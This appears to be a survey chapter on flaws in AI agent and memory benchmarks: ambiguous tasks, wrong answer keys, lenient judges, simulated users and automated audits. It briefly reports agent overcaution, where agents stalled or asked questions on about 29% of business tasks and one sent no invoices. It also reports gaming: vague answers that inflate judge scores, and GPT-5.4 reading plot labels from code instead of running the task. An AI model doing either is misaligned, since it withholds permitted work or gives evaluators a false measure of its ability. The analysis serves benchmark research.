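On 9 September, an employee in the simulated company gets two requests from the same colleague. An email asks her to send every unsent invoice with a balance of 1,500 or more, regardless of due date. A chat message asks her to send unsent invoices that are past their due date and have a positive balance. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied, sent no invoices, and scored 0 on both.

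Chen and colleagues treat the messages as two separate tasks. The wording mostly supports this reading, since neither message withdraws the other and each includes a request for its own confirmation email. The employee could send every invoice that meets either condition. But a careful employee might ask whether the second message was meant to correct the first, since asking does less harm than sending an invoice by mistake. Nothing in the mailbox confirms that the generator created two tasks.

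Such pairs are common. Across all models, agents stopped to ask or reported themselves blocked in 28.9% of their attempts at business-system tasks, and Chen and colleagues say the usual reason was same-day requests about one account. How the benchmark treats questions strongly affects the ranking. Stopping to ask accounts for 71% of the credit that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. If it had received answers and then done all of that work correctly, it would have scored about 0.87 instead of 0.54. That is an upper limit, and some of its questions were probably unnecessary, but a low score here can reflect caution as well as lack of skill.

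GPT-5.4 mini's score of 0.27 came from a similar confusion. On 6 May a colleague asked by chat for an update to some notes about a project review, and by email for an update to the review document. According to the agent, the employee replied to the email thread on 18 May that she had already sent it. Chen and colleagues fault the agent for trusting a reply on an older, closed thread, but by those dates the reply came twelve days after both requests. The agent still should have opened the notes to check whether they needed updating.

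Paired requests can also interfere with grading. An overdue invoice for 2,000 meets both of the colleague's conditions, so once the agent has sent it for one request, it no longer counts as unsent for the other. Chen and colleagues call a task ungradable if the agent fails it after an earlier task has changed its starting records in this way. This rule excluded between zero and seven tasks per run.

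The rule is lopsided because it counts successes on such a task but drops failures. A model that never found the task still gets a zero for it. If seven failures had been dropped from every Opus 5.5 run, counting them as zeros would lower its score from 0.70 to 0.66, a modest change but larger than the gap between the top two models. The generator has both requests in advance, so it could space them out or compute one joint answer for the pair.

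### What another model's success proves

Chen and colleagues defend some of the failed tasks by pointing to a model that passed them. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material in every run of the three risk-ledger tasks, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts. Opus 5.5 also emailed the list of failed jobs and got full marks. Chen and colleagues don't cite a model that passed the pair of invoice requests.

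A full score is good evidence of sufficiency. An agent with the same tools and workspace reached the recorded answer, so the files contained the answer and the grader could accept it. This is stronger evidence than replaying a stored solution, which shows only that the grader accepts the answer. Bercovich (2026) makes the related point in *Good Benchmarks* that a task author's solution may depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have if it goes straight to the answer without investigating.

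A single success can also show that a task that looks broken is solvable. Bercovich warns that it is usually a bad sign when several agents reach the same wrong answer. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, simulated a food delivery company and asked how many location reports its couriers' app had sent each month. The app sends a report every half hour when a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly ones, so the agents got every month wrong in 46 of 47 completed runs. In the remaining run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 added the missing reports back and passed. Every task in Argo-Bench also has a runnable solution that uses only the data visible to the agent, so the evidence that a task is solvable does not depend on one lucky run.

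Each AutoBuddy-Bench task gets up to 51 attempts, so a model could match the answer key by luck. If a guess matched the key 5% of the time, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of 51 independent guesses matched it. Nine successes out of nine are much less likely to be guesses, but they are not nine independent confirmations that the key is based on the right reading of the request. If a request can be read in two ways, a model that always reads it the same way will pass every time or fail every time.

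For the same reason, a model's success does not show that the task has only one reasonable answer. A model that never asks questions would send both sets of invoices and pass, even if it should have asked first. Bercovich suggests a better test, which is to add the disputed information to the task and run it again. For the invoices, one sentence stating that both requests stand would be enough. If Luna then sent them all correctly, its zeros would reflect uncertainty about the request, not an inability to handle invoices. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a set of budget tasks. A hint that described the purpose of courier bonuses and said the data contained a useful experiment raised the mean score from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100.

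### OrgForge's log of events

OrgForge separates facts from prose more strictly. An ordinary program tracks who is on call, which systems are down, who owns each ticket and which customers depend on which component. Language models propose the day's activities, and the program rejects proposals that break its rules, such as one involving an employee who doesn't exist. The program logs each accepted event and gives the relevant facts to a model, which writes the chat thread, ticket or report. A 60-day run with 41 employees produced 4,788 documents.

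The log also makes the absence of an email informative. Customers send email only when something in the simulation triggers it, such as a failure in a component they use. A test can therefore include questions about which customers were affected by an outage but never contacted support. If a model had written the mailbox freely, a complaint might be missing only because the model happened not to generate one.

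Flynt's worked example asks why an invoice includes a 200-dollar credit. A database failure lasts 62.3 hours and touches three calendar days. The contract allows one day, so two days count as a breach. The customer pays 5,000 dollars a month and gets 2% back for each of those days:

credit = 5,000 × 0.02 × (3 − 1) = 200 dollars.

The invoice gives the amount, a report on the failure gives the cause, and the solver has to connect them. The example dates the report to day 9, although the failure ends on day 10. The arithmetic is right, but the rule has odd results. By the same formula, a two-hour failure that runs past midnight brings a credit of 100 dollars because it touches two calendar days, while a 23-hour failure within one day brings none. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge the same limit in their own system, where the task and its grader come from one specification and will match even if that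 specification gets the business logic wrong.

The program separates facts from prose less strictly than Flynt claims. It reads the verdicts of code reviews from a field that a model fills in, and a model's assessment of a customer's reply can move a sales deal to its next stage. Flynt, however, writes that no field in the log comes from a model's output. The log can still be correct, since it records what the program did, but a document can be misleading. For example, if a model writes a favourable review but enters "changes requested" as the verdict, the program sends the code back, and someone who reads only the review would expect the code to have passed.

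Flynt tested whether OrgForge's documents match the log for ten incidents. The documents scored 0.996 out of 1 on an automatic measure of fidelity that combines names, numbers and whether the text supports the recorded facts. Two simpler methods, in which a model wrote documents from a short brief, scored 0.54 and 0.53. The comparison is uneven, because Flynt checked OrgForge's documents against the log and the others against the brief. Flynt also used about 20 documents per incident for OrgForge and five for the others. The number check allows an error of 15%, so a report that gave the 62-hour failure as 55 hours would pass.

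The more serious gap is that the fidelity score checks whether the text contains the recorded facts but hardly checks what else the model added. A separate check looks for names, components and ticket numbers that don't belong, but a model could still write that the backup contract expires on Friday, which contains none of these. That would be a rival problem like those in PROBE's distractors, and the log would not include it.

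### Checks by people and tests of realism

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Flynt reports having people attempt the tasks, review the answers or judge whether the documents are realistic. Flynt leaves formal benchmarks to later work, but has since used the simulator in *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) to test the detection of insider threats. The printed AutoBuddy-Bench requests suggest that realism is worth testing. In the chat about the failed jobs, the sender refers to himself by name, as a filled-in template might, when he complains that he "still hasn't had anything on it by email". That complaint is also the only sign that he wants an email, so a person could easily have made GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake of replying in the chat.

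Other builders of simulated companies have tested realism in different ways. Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote a program that looks for signs that records were generated, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. It flagged 55.2% of the records at first and none after they revised the generator. The zero shows that they removed the signs they knew about, since they used the same program to guide the revisions. For Argo-Bench, Tomitsuka and colleagues calibrated their company against New York City's published figures on food delivery and had three consultants assess the database design. The consultants found it realistic except for a few omissions, the largest being the outdated and contradictory tables that build up in real companies. Tomitsuka and colleagues had left these out on purpose, because when two tables conflict, the right answer depends on unwritten conventions. They therefore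 offer Argo-Bench as a way to compare agents, not to estimate how well one would do in a real company.

A more direct check is to have people do the tasks. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 computer tasks, two people independently completed each task and checked whether the instructions and scoring were fair. AutoBuddy-Bench has only 120 tasks, so the same check would be practical. It would also show whether two office workers who received both invoice requests would send the invoices or ask first.

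## AgentPersonaBench and other tests with simulated people

In PROBE, the persona comes from a LinkedIn profile and shapes the files. In LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, invented personas shape the dialogue. Once that material exists, neither benchmark uses the persona again. In other benchmarks, a language model plays the persona during the test. This may be the tested model itself, or another model that the tested model has to serve or examine. These tests can measure how an agent deals with people, which fixed files cannot. But part of each item is generated during the conversation, so a builder cannot check the whole item in advance.

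### Can an agent pass without the persona?

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts in keeping with a persona in its instructions. Each task starts from one trait, such as a vegan diet. The builders draw a complete profile with that trait from a collection of a million synthetic profiles, so the diet appears among hundreds of other attributes. They then write an everyday errand whose outcome should depend on the trait, without mentioning the trait. For example, the vegan persona has to order dinner, and the agent passes if nothing in the order contains animal products.

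The same errand can come in four forms, or surfaces. In the questionnaire, the agent answers three questions, each offering two plant-based and two meat dishes. In the chat, the persona asks an assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant keeps suggesting animal products ("just one salmon night?"). The other two surfaces are a restaurant website and a desktop ordering program, where code inspects the final order. Across the benchmark, code performs 78.5% of the checks and a judge the rest.

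Before admitting a task, Huang and colleagues check whether an agent could pass it without using the persona, which is the necessity requirement with the persona as the evidence. An automatic audit first scans everything the agent can see during the errand for the name of the trait and any labels that reveal the verdict. A menu may list chickpeas, rice and coconut milk, because these are objective properties of a dish and the agent still has to connect them with the customer's diet. A label such as "right choice for this customer" would fail the audit, because an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the customer. The rule makes the tasks slightly less realistic, since many real menus mark their vegan dishes.

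The audit also tests strategies that ignore the content, such as always choosing the first option. Random choices pass the vegan questionnaire 12.5% of the time (0.5³). A parity check then requires all four versions of a task to use the same measure, number of answers and pass threshold, so that no version is easier just because it involves fewer choices.

People check what code cannot, such as whether 20 words is a sensible limit for a "terse" persona, or whether a note like "never mentions alcohol" hints at the trait. Fourteen reviewers examined 3,882 candidate tasks and sent 1,957 back at least once. Some revisions were probably minor, but sending back about half the tasks is a good argument against releasing such tasks unreviewed.

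These checks only partly answer the admission question, because an agent without the persona would not choose at random. Suppose a model with no persona prefers healthy food and picks plant-based dishes 80% of the time. It would pass the vegan questionnaire 51% of the time (0.8³) and get credit for acting like a vegan. A removal test would be easy to run because the builders already define a contrasting value for each trait. They could delete the trait or swap in its opposite and see whether the choices change. Huang and colleagues report no run with the persona removed, so their scores include an unknown contribution from the models' default preferences.

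### Tastes, rules and four surfaces

Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks, the best result among 20 models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9%, GPT-6 Astra 82.1% and the weakest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 50.5%. Fifteen of the 20 models scored lowest on the chat surface, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pressure from the other speaker.

That pressure affected some traits much more than others. Between the questionnaire and the chat, the median pass rate fell from 81% to 49% for food and from 67% to 34% for sports, but it hardly changed for personal values. Models may give up tastes more easily than values. Alternatively, the answer key may treat tastes as rules. A tennis fan can agree to watch some football and still be a tennis fan, whereas a vegan who accepts the salmon has broken the diet.

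The same doubt about uniqueness applies to a persona who is sceptical of social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed this persona's task because they put photo-sharing and public-feed apps on a new device, as plenty of real sceptics do. Huang and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of consistency with a declared trait, not as a prediction of what people would do. What is consistent with the trait and what people would do are nearly the same for a strict trait like veganism, but can differ a lot for a mild preference.

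Huang and colleagues also compared 140 scenarios that exist on all four surfaces. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of them on each surface, but only 64% on all four. Most of that drop is expected because passing on all four surfaces is a stricter requirement than passing on one. If its results on the four surfaces were independent, it would pass all four 52% of the time (0.85 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.80).

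Chance also accounts for some of the disagreement between surfaces. Astra's result differed between the questionnaire and the chat in 19% of the scenarios. When Huang and colleagues reran two other models on identical tasks, pairs of runs disagreed in 8 to 26% of cases. A single run on each surface therefore can't show that a particular persona holds up in a questionnaire but not in conversation.

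### The student who knows too much

A model can also play a persona badly by being too capable. Challen and Zilles (2026) ran into this problem with the chat-based exam they describe in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*. An AI interviewer questions the student, while a hidden evaluator grades the answers and guides the interviewer. Before any real students took the exam, Challen and Zilles tested it on simulated students, each with an intended grade.

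The intended grade is the answer key, and it is right only if the simulated student shows as little knowledge as planned. A model told to be clueless about the Turing test may still produce a correct statement about it, because the model learned about the test in training. If the evaluator then gives a passing grade, the key wrongly counts that grade as an error.

Challen and Zilles solved this by inventing a topic. The "Korvath Procedure" is a fictional method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, with a fictional inventor, a fictional 2011 paper, components and a pass condition. The strong student's instructions contain the full description, the weaker students' instructions contain parts of it, and the failing student's contain none of it. The procedure was not in any model's training data, so these instructions are the only source of its details. The builder can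 therefore control exactly what information each student has, which is impossible with a real topic.

All 11 personas received their intended grades, and the conversations passed all 619 automatic checks. Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it behaved as they wanted, so these results are not an independent estimate of its accuracy. The tests were useful later, when a rerun showed that a change to the prompts had given some of the weaker personas the wrong grades.

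The control makes the students less realistic. A real weak student has half-remembered lectures, common misconceptions and guesses borrowed from related subjects, none of which exist for an invented topic. The evaluator also has no outside knowledge of the Korvath Procedure, so the test can't show whether the evaluator would use its own knowledge to fill the gaps in a vague answer about the Turing test. After the exam went into use in a class of 11 students, a review of the transcripts showed a related weakness in the grading, which needed to be stricter about crediting only the student's ideas and not the interviewer's.

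Invented names can carry information too. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real items with made-up twins, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They told each persona that it had never heard of the real item, and across 96 questions to each of two models, the personas never claimed to know it. Yet in a separate rating experiment with five models, personas given the same statement rated real items with favourable reputations 0.32 points above their twins on a seven-point scale. A benchmark builder therefore can't rely on asking a persona what it knows.

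With no persona, models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones, which suggests that the made-up names kept some hints of the originals. The Korvath Procedure probably has a milder version of this problem. Its name reveals little, but anyone asked how to tell whether an ecosystem is self-sustaining could reasonably guess that stable populations matter.

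Long conversations give a persona more chances to break its profile. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied models that play schoolchildren for teachers to practise on. They reran moments in a subtraction lesson when GPT-5.3-chat had shown more skill than its profile allowed. The model broke its profile again in 62% of runs when given only the teacher's last question, and in 70 to 90%, depending on the format, when also given the earlier conversation. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of conversation, because every case came from a conversation in which that model had already failed. Even so, a builder who tests a persona only with isolated questions will probably miss some failures.

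*HACHIMI-II* (2026) keeps the real topic by asking a model to predict what a particular learner will answer, instead of telling it to act like a weak student. Knowing the correct solution helps with this task. On three sets of test questions, the spread of accuracy among simulated students was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the spread among real students than with the best role-playing method. But this approach presumably requires some record of the learner, which an invented persona doesn't have.

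### Difficult customers and impossible tasks

A persona can also change how hard a task is. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) measured this in *GAUGE* using τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench in which a model plays the customer. They ran 12 versions of one agent on retail tasks, including versions deliberately degraded with limits on steps or output length. On average, checks, mostly of the shop's database, confirmed success on about 47% of attempts with the standard customer and about 27% with six personas who varied in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness.

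Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that testing with a single cooperative customer hides failures. That is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't establish it, because if an impatient customer leaves before giving an order number, no agent can complete the task. The database then looks the same as if the agent had made a mistake.

Asking whether the customer was satisfied does not show whether the agent completed the task. Three people rated 150 conversations and were satisfied with 40 of them. The agent had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical personas, but simulated satisfaction differed between the two by 1.2 points out of seven. A judge with access to the customer's goal and the agent's actions did much better. The agent had failed in 20% of the conversations the judge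 accepted, compared with 40% of all those it graded.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) present TIPER, a method that searches for personas that make a given agent fail while the task stays solvable. The simulated user must keep to the assigned goal, the facts of the task and the limits of the environment, a condition they call task integrity. The condition is meant to prevent errors like those they found in τ-Trait, an earlier benchmark with varied user traits, where the simulated user had made a task-critical error in 244 of 872 conversations (28%).

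Let ρ(p) be the share of conversations with persona p that preserve task integrity, and J(p) the agent's score on those conversations alone, averaged over tasks. With p₀ as the standard user, the aim is to

maximise J(p₀) − J(p), subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the share of broken conversations that the builder will tolerate. A persona who never reveals the order number gains nothing under this rule. Its conversations drop out of J and lower ρ.

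The search starts from the standard user. A model reads the conversations, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites the persona to exploit it, for example by having the user reveal requirements one at a time. A first filter rejects personas that are unclear, tied to one task or inconsistent with the assigned goal. The remaining personas talk to the agent, and judges check the failed conversations for mistakes by the user. If too many of those conversations contain such mistakes, the search discards the persona. The winning persona is then tested on tasks not used in the search.

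GPT-5.4's score fell in all 12 settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 points. In a blinded audit, people read 150 failures that the judges had accepted. They found the task valid in 148 and an identifiable agent error in 143, which is good evidence that the agent caused most of the failures. The check on failed conversations also made the search more effective. Without it, the drop on telecom tasks shrank from 25.3 points to 10.5, perhaps because tricks that break one task do not carry over to new ones.

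The difficulty depends heavily on which model plays the persona. The 25.3-point drop occurred with GPT-5.4 as the simulated user. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the same persona with the same agent, the drop was 4.9 points. A written persona therefore does not determine an item's difficulty by itself, and a benchmark needs to use the same simulator model throughout and report which one. TIPER also searches for the most troublesome users, so its scores do not estimate how well an agent would do with ordinary customers.

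### How closely simulated people match real ones

Even ordinary simulated customers differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did, volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. An agent that is bad at asking questions could therefore score well with the simulators but do badly with people.

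Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents scored lower with simulated users than with human users on hard retail tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a constant would not correct the scores. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to nine points.

A simulated population can still be useful for comparing systems. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent to moving the test to a different population, such as from New York to Jakarta, if two conditions hold. The developer must see only the overall score, and the score must depend only on what the developer submits, not on how it was produced. A developer who reads the simulated conversations and tunes an agent to them breaks the first condition.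 Even when both conditions hold, the proof does not guarantee that the system that scores best with personas would score best with people.

Stereotypes are a more direct threat to tests built on invented people, because they can create shortcuts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of real survey respondents. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. If a generator invents people this predictable, a tested model can guess their opinions from the profile without reading their emails or conversations. A partial-input test that supplies only the profile and the question would show how often such guesses succeed.

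## LoCoMo: invented conversations with errors in the answer key

LoCoMo (2024) tests whether an AI system can answer questions about a long chat between two friends. A language model wrote the chats, but people edited them and probably wrote the questions, so LoCoMo had more human attention than PROBE. But outside auditors counted about one in sixteen answers in its key as wrong. Researchers still use the benchmark. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) tests a memory method on the same 1,540 questions that the auditors checked.

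### From event graph to conversation

The generator first expands a few life attributes into a persona with a name, an age, a job and a family. It then writes an event graph, which lists dated events in the persona's life and the earlier events that caused each one. It is prompted first for three unconnected events and then, repeatedly, for more events that follow from the existing ones. For example, one persona, Jack, wants to be a hotel manager, enrols in a course in July and posts happily about it three months later.

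Two model agents, one for each persona, then chat over many sessions. Each agent works from a summary of the previous sessions and a database of observations about both speakers. To share a photo, an agent writes a caption, a model turns the caption into a search query, and a program fetches a matching image from the web. Systems that can read only text get a machine-written caption of the fetched image instead.

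Human annotators edited LoCoMo's generated conversations, a step with no equivalent in PROBE. They removed or replaced unsuitable photos, fixed contradictions and changed the dialogue to fit the event graph. In one chat, a speaker's postcard came from a grandmother in one passage and from an antique shop in another, so the annotator wrote that the grandmother had got it from the shop. Annotators also deleted events from the graph if the conversation never mentioned them.

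An early version of LoCoMo had 50 conversations and 7,512 questions. The version that Penfield Labs audited has ten conversations, averaging about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens each. Some questions need one session, some need several, and others need reasoning about dates or general knowledge. A fifth category contains adversarial questions meant to trick the system, but most evaluations omit it and use the other 1,540 questions. Annotators for *REALTALK* (2025), a later benchmark of real conversations, wrote its questions using LoCoMo's procedure, which suggests that people wrote LoCoMo's questions too.

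### Ninety-nine wrong answers

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports that 99 of the 1,540 recorded answers (6.4%) contain errors that affect the score. A system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%. For comparison, Penfield Labs cites the 3.3% average error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in ten widely used machine-learning benchmarks.

One recorded answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB". In the conversation, the speaker shares a photo of the car and calls it "this beauty", and the caption reads "a red sports car". The model appears only in the search query for the photo, a field that memory systems never receive. The item fails the sufficiency requirement because even a careful reader could not derive the recorded answer from the evidence. The most complete answer the conversation supports is "a red sports car".

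The error also shows how human checking can go wrong. Whoever wrote the answer presumably had the full data file open, including the query, and did not notice that the tested system would be given less of it. The early question about customer calls in Era by Eon had the same kind of fault.

Other errors are plain mistakes. In one question, a speaker says on a Thursday that something happened "last Saturday", but the key gives the Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that correctly tracks who said what will lose points on all of them. LoCoMo's builders knew about this risk, because they had listed wrong attribution among the typical errors language models make when they summarise these conversations.

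Penfield Labs has a reason to find fault with LoCoMo, because its rivals advertise their scores on the benchmark. In a later post about another project's perfect LoCoMo score, Penfield states that it works on a different memory project. But it published all 99 errors with its methodology and scripts, so anyone can compare the disputed answers with the conversations. The examples it describes are errors of fact.

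Zep provides some support for these criticisms, though not for the count. It reports that the adversarial category lacks correct answers and that some questions about images contain errors. Like Penfield, Zep has an interest in the matter because it sells a memory system, and it made these complaints while disputing the results of a competitor, Mem0.

### A judge that accepts vague answers

Published evaluations now commonly use GPT-4o-mini to grade LoCoMo answers. This judge is a later addition, since the model did not exist when the original experiments were done in January 2024. To test it, Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and graded these answers with the prompts and settings from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of the wrong answers.

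That figure mostly reflects vague wrong answers, which named the right topic but left out every detail. The judge accepted nearly two thirds of these, but it rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. If all three figures describe the same set of answers, more than nine in ten must have been vague.

In an invented example, a question asks what kind of screenplay Joanna finished, and the key is "a mix of drama and romance". "A comedy" would probably fail, but "she talked about a writing project she was proud of" might well pass. Memory systems often fail by finding the right conversation but not the right sentence, and they then give vague answers like the second one. A test with deliberately vague answers would also show whether PROBE's judge gives them 0, as its rubric requires.

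Repeating the grading doesn't solve this problem. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) runs a GPT-4o-mini judge three times and reports the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the judge's verdicts vary at random, but it will be small for a judge that consistently accepts vague answers. The same paper also reports F1 and BLEU-1, two crude measures of word overlap with the key, and a vague answer would score badly on both.

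### How the two faults change scores and rankings

Let a be the share of questions that a system really answers correctly, e the share of wrong keys, and q the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Assume that the judge accepts every correct answer when the key is right and rejects it when the key is wrong, and that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions. Then

score = a(1 − e) + q(1 − a).

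The wrong keys reduce the first term, and the lenient judge adds the second. With e at 6.4%, two systems with true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70 would get these scores:

| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | True accuracy 0.60 | True accuracy 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 11% (the rate for specific errors) | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 63% (close to the rate for vague answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 |

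In the middle row, the two faults nearly cancel out. In the last row, both scores are far too high, and the gap between the systems shrinks from ten points to three. The ranking is still correct in every row because both systems are graded against the same wrong keys and with the same leniency.

The order can change if the systems make different kinds of mistakes. If the better system guesses a specific name or date when unsure, while the worse one gives a vague reply, the better system scores 0.69 and the worse one 0.81. Developers write their own answer prompts for LoCoMo, so a prompt that encourages vague answers could raise a system's score without improving its memory.

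Even when a judge accepts 63% of wrong answers, a three-point gap can still reflect a real difference if both systems fail in the same way. Penfield Labs goes too far in concluding that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted, because that figure is the share of wrong answers accepted, not a margin of error on the score. Sampling error is a separate problem. With 1,540 independent questions, it would be about 2.3 points either way on a score of 0.70, and questions from only ten conversations are not fully independent. Penfield's *Proposal* for a new benchmark reports that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single question category are statistically indistinguishable from noise.

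The same calculation weakens Penfield's claim that the wrong keys make a score of 100% mathematically impossible. They would if the judge rejected every answer that contradicted the key. But a correct answer to one of the 99 bad questions differs from the key as a specific error would, and the judge accepts about 11% of specific errors. A perfect system would therefore score about 94.3%, rather than the 93.6% it would get from a strict judge. The judge could in principle accept all 99 answers, but the chance is negligible, so a reported score of 100% is still a good reason to examine the method behind it.

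Wrong keys change a ranking when they lower some systems' scores more than others'. A system that gets the speakers right on the 24 misattributed questions can score up to 1.6 points lower than one that makes the same mistakes as the key. That gap matters only when scores are close, as they often are on old benchmarks. Stanford AI Lab describes an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in which up to 5% of the questions, 88 in all, are flawed. After the researchers revised the questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared. Strong models answer nearly all of GSM8K's valid questions correctly, so the flawed ones accounted for much of the original ranking.

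Errors also spread when new benchmarks reuse old questions. According to Penfield Labs, LoCoMo-Plus, a later extension, includes all 1,540 questions with their 99 errors. It also adds a new kind of question. For example, a speaker adopts a rescue dog and much later asks what pet food to buy, without mentioning the dog. LoCoMo-Plus has a better judging procedure too, but its developers validated it only on the new questions.

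### Memory or a large context window

Another complaint is that LoCoMo doesn't require a model to store or retrieve anything, because the model can reread the entire conversation for each question. A LoCoMo conversation has about 16,000 tokens, and current models have context windows (the amount of text they can read at once) of at least 200,000. Zep points out that in Mem0's own results, a model given the whole conversation scored about 73%, while the best score for Mem0's memory system was about 68%.

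LongMemEval, another test of long-term memory, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The questions cover facts from one or several sessions, dates, facts that change over time, and cases where the assistant should decline to answer. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, supplies about 115,000 tokens per question. Penfield Labs calls it a context-window test because that much text also fits in the context windows of most current models.

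Penfield's own example is less clear-cut. GPT-4o, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, scored 60.20% when given the full text and 84.23% with a memory system made by the company Mastra. Penfield Labs attributes most of the gain to compressing the text so that it fits more comfortably. But selecting what to keep is much of what a memory system is for. The result shows that GPT-4o did not use the full text well even though it fit in the window. Newer models handle long texts better, so the gap has probably shrunk.

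Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is used to show. Someone who wants to know if an assistant can answer questions about earlier chats has no reason to object when it rereads them, except for the cost. A company that advertises its product's memory needs to show that the product beats rereading. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* includes a model that gets the entire history as one of its comparisons. This shows what the score would be without the memory component, just as a removal test shows what it would be without the evidence.

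*Beyond a Million Tokens* introduces BEAM, which has 2,000 questions about 100 automatically generated conversations of up to ten million tokens each. Ten million tokens are about 7.5 million words, which would take a person around 500 hours to read, so checking a conversation of that length for contradictions by hand is impractical. If LoCoMo's annotators overlooked errors in conversations that take under an hour to read, reviewers have little chance of finding them in BEAM's longest ones.

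### Models that check benchmarks

A language model can read that much, so several groups have tried to automate the audit. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between the parts of a task. It gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grading program and software setup. The model examines each part in turn, merges findings with the same cause, and reports each suspected defect with the evidence and a confidence level. A person then decides whether the defect is real.

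Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. It found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. One instruction names a data file that the reference solution doesn't use. Another requires drugs in SMILES, a notation that encodes a molecule's structure as text, but the grading program checks for the drug's name, "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

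The 12 confirmed defects do not show how many others BenchGuard missed, because there was no separate list to compare them with. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test. Independent experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues broke these revisions down into 24 issues. Five models working separately found 20 of the 24 between them, and the best single model found 13. The count of 20 comes from a language model that judged which findings matched the experts' issues. Two other models given the same job counted 19 and 17.

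In 21 of the 24 issues, the question had no single answer because it left out something the solver needed, such as whether "average density" meant the average over the whole genome or the mean of the chromosomes' separate averages. The one issue that all five models missed was also an ambiguous term, "frequency ratio".

The audit of the 50 tasks cost less than 15 dollars and produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates from different models. Of these, 272 did not match anything the experts had revised. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 in under an hour and judged only 24, spread across five tasks, to be strong signs of a defect. In one of these tasks, the grading program deletes a minus sign. In another, the reference solution drops two samples, although the instruction doesn't mention this. All five models noticed the omission, but the experts had not.

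Repairs to ScienceAgentBench that started from these findings changed the reported scores by between −1.9 and +2.0 points. This can be a large relative change for a weak model such as the base version of Qwen3-8B, which rose from 6.5% to 8.2%.

*Fantastic Bugs*, the method behind the GSM8K example, uses the answers of many models to find flawed questions. If a test measures one ability, models that do well overall should also do better on each question. The method flags questions where the answers depart from this pattern, for example because strong models fail and weak ones pass, and experts then read them. In the best result across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed, which is much better than reading at random. That figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed. A question with a wrong key would not stand out if every model failed it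 equally often, and the Ferrari question may be one of these. The method also needs results from many models, so a builder can't use it before any models have taken the test.

Another approach is to read the record of what an agent did during the test. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, each a language model prompted to look for one kind of flaw. Five people reviewed a sample of the results from five benchmarks. The table shows how the scanners based on GPT-5.4 performed. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

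| Flaw | Share of flawed transcripts found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is easy to guess | 93% | about 61% |
| The agent can see the answer | 70% | about 39% |
| A tool is broken | 74% | about 17% |
| The answer format is unclear | 25% | about 38% |

The scanners found a clear shortcut in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One task is to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting code without running the programs. According to Mohl and colleagues, nobody seems to have reported this weakness before.

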